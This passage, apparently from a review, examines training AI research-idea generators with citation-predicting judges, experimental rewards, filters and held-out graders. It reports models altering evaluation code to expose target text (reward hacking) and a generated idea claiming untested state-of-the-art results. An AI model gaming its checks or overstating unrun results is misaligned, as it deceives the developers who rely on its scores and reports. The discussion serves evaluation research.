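A judge that predicts citations can also provide the reward for training another model. Tong and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge, their citation-trained model, to train an idea generator called Scientific Thinker. The generator reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, an idea that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71.

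Three frontier models then compared Scientific Thinker's ideas with those of the untrained generator. The majority chose its idea over the untrained generator's for 81.5% of 200 papers from the training period and 83.0% of 200 later papers.

In both tests, more than 60% of that gain came without citation training. Tong and colleagues also trained a generator with the same judge before its citation training, and it won 73.0% and 70.5% of its comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. Citation training added 8.5 points in one test and 12.5 in the other, and chance is unlikely to explain both. But these results only show that other language models preferred the ideas. Nobody carried the ideas out, and the three models may favour the same kind of abstract as the judge.

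Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, fixed the research goal and rewarded the model for the method it proposed. They extracted a goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, left out the results, and sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from at most about 0.3 in the lowest class to 40 or more in the highest. Their judge correctly classified 48% of new papers, compared with 28% for GPT-5, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.756 with the true classes.

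That correlation may not show how well the judge would work in training. Each paper supplied one goal and one idea, so the judge could do well by recognising which goals attract citations. During training, it has to compare several ideas for the same goal, where that knowledge is useless. A developer could check this by giving the judge only the goals and measuring how accurate it still is.

To test the generator, Kale and colleagues used three OpenAI models to rate whether each new idea was impactful compared with the real paper's idea for the same goal. The share of ideas rated impactful by majority vote rose from 30.7% for the original model to 51.7% after reinforcement learning. All three evaluators ranked the trained model first, but GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% of its ideas impactful and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%.

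One of the trained model's ideas, a method for detecting fake faces, is described as achieving state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks with far fewer labelled examples, although nobody had run it. One example can't show how common such untested claims are, but it shows why a generator's output needs checking before a judge scores it.

*HindSight* gives another reason to distrust the win rates. It compared two idea generators, one that could look up papers and one that couldn't, by matching their ideas to papers published over the next 30 months. A model judge scored them almost the same overall, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but the ideas from the generator that could look up papers scored 2.5 times as high on later impact. Among those ideas, the ones the judge rated as more novel tended to have less later impact, with a correlation of −0.29.

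Much of the 2.5-fold gap comes from whether an idea resembled any later paper. Of the ideas from the generator that could look up papers, 81% did, compared with 42% of the others. Among ideas with a match, the gap was only about 1.3-fold. Specific ideas are easier to match, and an original idea that nobody pursued scores zero, so the judge may have been less wrong than the 2.5-fold gap makes it look. Still, the study provides no evidence that ideas a model scores higher have greater impact later.

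### Using experimental results as the reward

Where experiments are quick, a developer can use their measured results instead of a judge's scores. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* tried this on two machine learning tasks by training a model on the measured performance of its own ideas. The average idea improved, but the best one didn't. The model had converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement and reliably produced some reward.

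That is a poor outcome when a few ideas hold most of the value, because a developer looking for a discovery needs the best idea, not a good average. A search that kept the weights fixed and showed the model earlier results did better. On one task it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student solution in a Stanford course. On the other it cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was 2.1 minutes.

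Real results don't rule out cheating either. During development, models changed the code several times in ways that let a language model see the text it was supposed to predict, so the researchers had to lock the evaluation.

Testing ideas by experiment takes a large but predictable amount of computing. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), each batch of ideas occupied 256 graphics processors on one task and 1,024 on the other. At 25 minutes a run, a batch on the larger task uses about 430 processor-hours. Ideas that need a clinical trial can't be tested in batches like this.

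### Filtering out poor work

The most cautious way to use a weak judge is to remove the candidates it scores lowest and leave the rest unranked. At an *r* of 0.2, discarding the bottom tenth by score loses 3% of the true top 1%. Discarding the bottom half loses 29%, compared with 50% for a random cut. Losing 29% may be acceptable if testing is expensive.

However, filtering achieves little else. Removing the bottom half raises the average value of what remains by only 0.16 standard deviations. Filtering works better when it targets faults a grader can detect reliably, such as a dataset that doesn't exist or an error in a proof.

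A developer can build the same caution into training by giving every plan that passes the filter the same reward. Under GRPO, a model learns only from differences in reward among its attempts at the same goal, so once they all pass, training no longer pushes it to add experiments to an acceptable plan.

Discouraging bad habits may matter more than rewarding good ones. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained idea generators on the tastes of individual researchers, some human and some language models. The reward also subtracted points when a separate grader found an idea unfaithful to earlier work, unoriginal, infeasible, insignificant or incoherent. In one comparison, a model playing the researcher preferred the full version to one trained without these penalties in 69 of 76 pairs. Another model also rewrote each idea in neutral language before it was scored for taste, so that confident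 wording wouldn't earn a reward. The full version beat one without the rewriting in 45 of 76 pairs, which could be due to chance.

Another cautious option is to select from a few candidates without training the generator, but this may give up substantial gains. The same model chose the trained generator's idea over the best of eight ideas from the untrained generator in 60 of 76 pairs. That model's ratings were used to train the reward, so the result measures its preferences, not scientific value.

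### Stopping early with a held-out grader

A held-out grader can show when to stop training, but the training judge can't, because its scores usually keep rising. If the held-out grader's score levels off, further training is a waste of money, and if it falls, the model is getting worse. The size of the gap between the two graders matters less, since one may be stricter.

Yang and colleagues' held-out judge cost 20 times as much to run as their training judge, so they used it only every 20 steps. If the held-out judge grades one answer for every 40 that the training judge grades, it raises the total grading cost by 50%.

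Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that doesn't require an outside grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. A developer would still want to confirm this on research plans before relying on it.

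A held-out grader's scores become less reliable the more a developer uses them to make choices. A developer who picks the best of 30 saved versions by the grader's score is partly selecting for the grader's errors, and needs another grader for the final evaluation. A held-out grader should come from a different company than the training judge and should make at least some of its judgments without the rubric. It may still share the training judge's blind spots, so the developer also needs some evidence that doesn't come from a model.

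### Carrying out a random sample of ideas

The only way to find out whether higher scores mean better research is to do some of the research, including some that the judge scored low.

Testing some ideas at random gives up less value when the judge is weak. If the developer with ten thousand ideas and fifty places uses a judge with an *r* of 0.2, the fifty best-scored ideas have an average value 0.58 standard deviations above the mean. Giving ten of those places to randomly chosen ideas lowers the average across all fifty to 0.47. Ten ideas are too few to estimate a correlation, but after ten such rounds the developer would have 100, enough to estimate *r* to within about 0.2 either way.

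A second random sample can show whether training helped. The developer draws ideas from the model before and after training, hides which version produced each idea, and has people or agents carry them out. With 50 ideas from each version, the comparison would reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 175 ideas from each.

Whether that is feasible depends on the field. Researchers in the study by Si and colleagues needed 103 hours per idea, so 100 ideas would take one person between five and six years. An automated system can run 100 small machine learning experiments in a day. In medicine, a developer might manage a handful of pilot studies, too few to justify training hard on the judge's scores.
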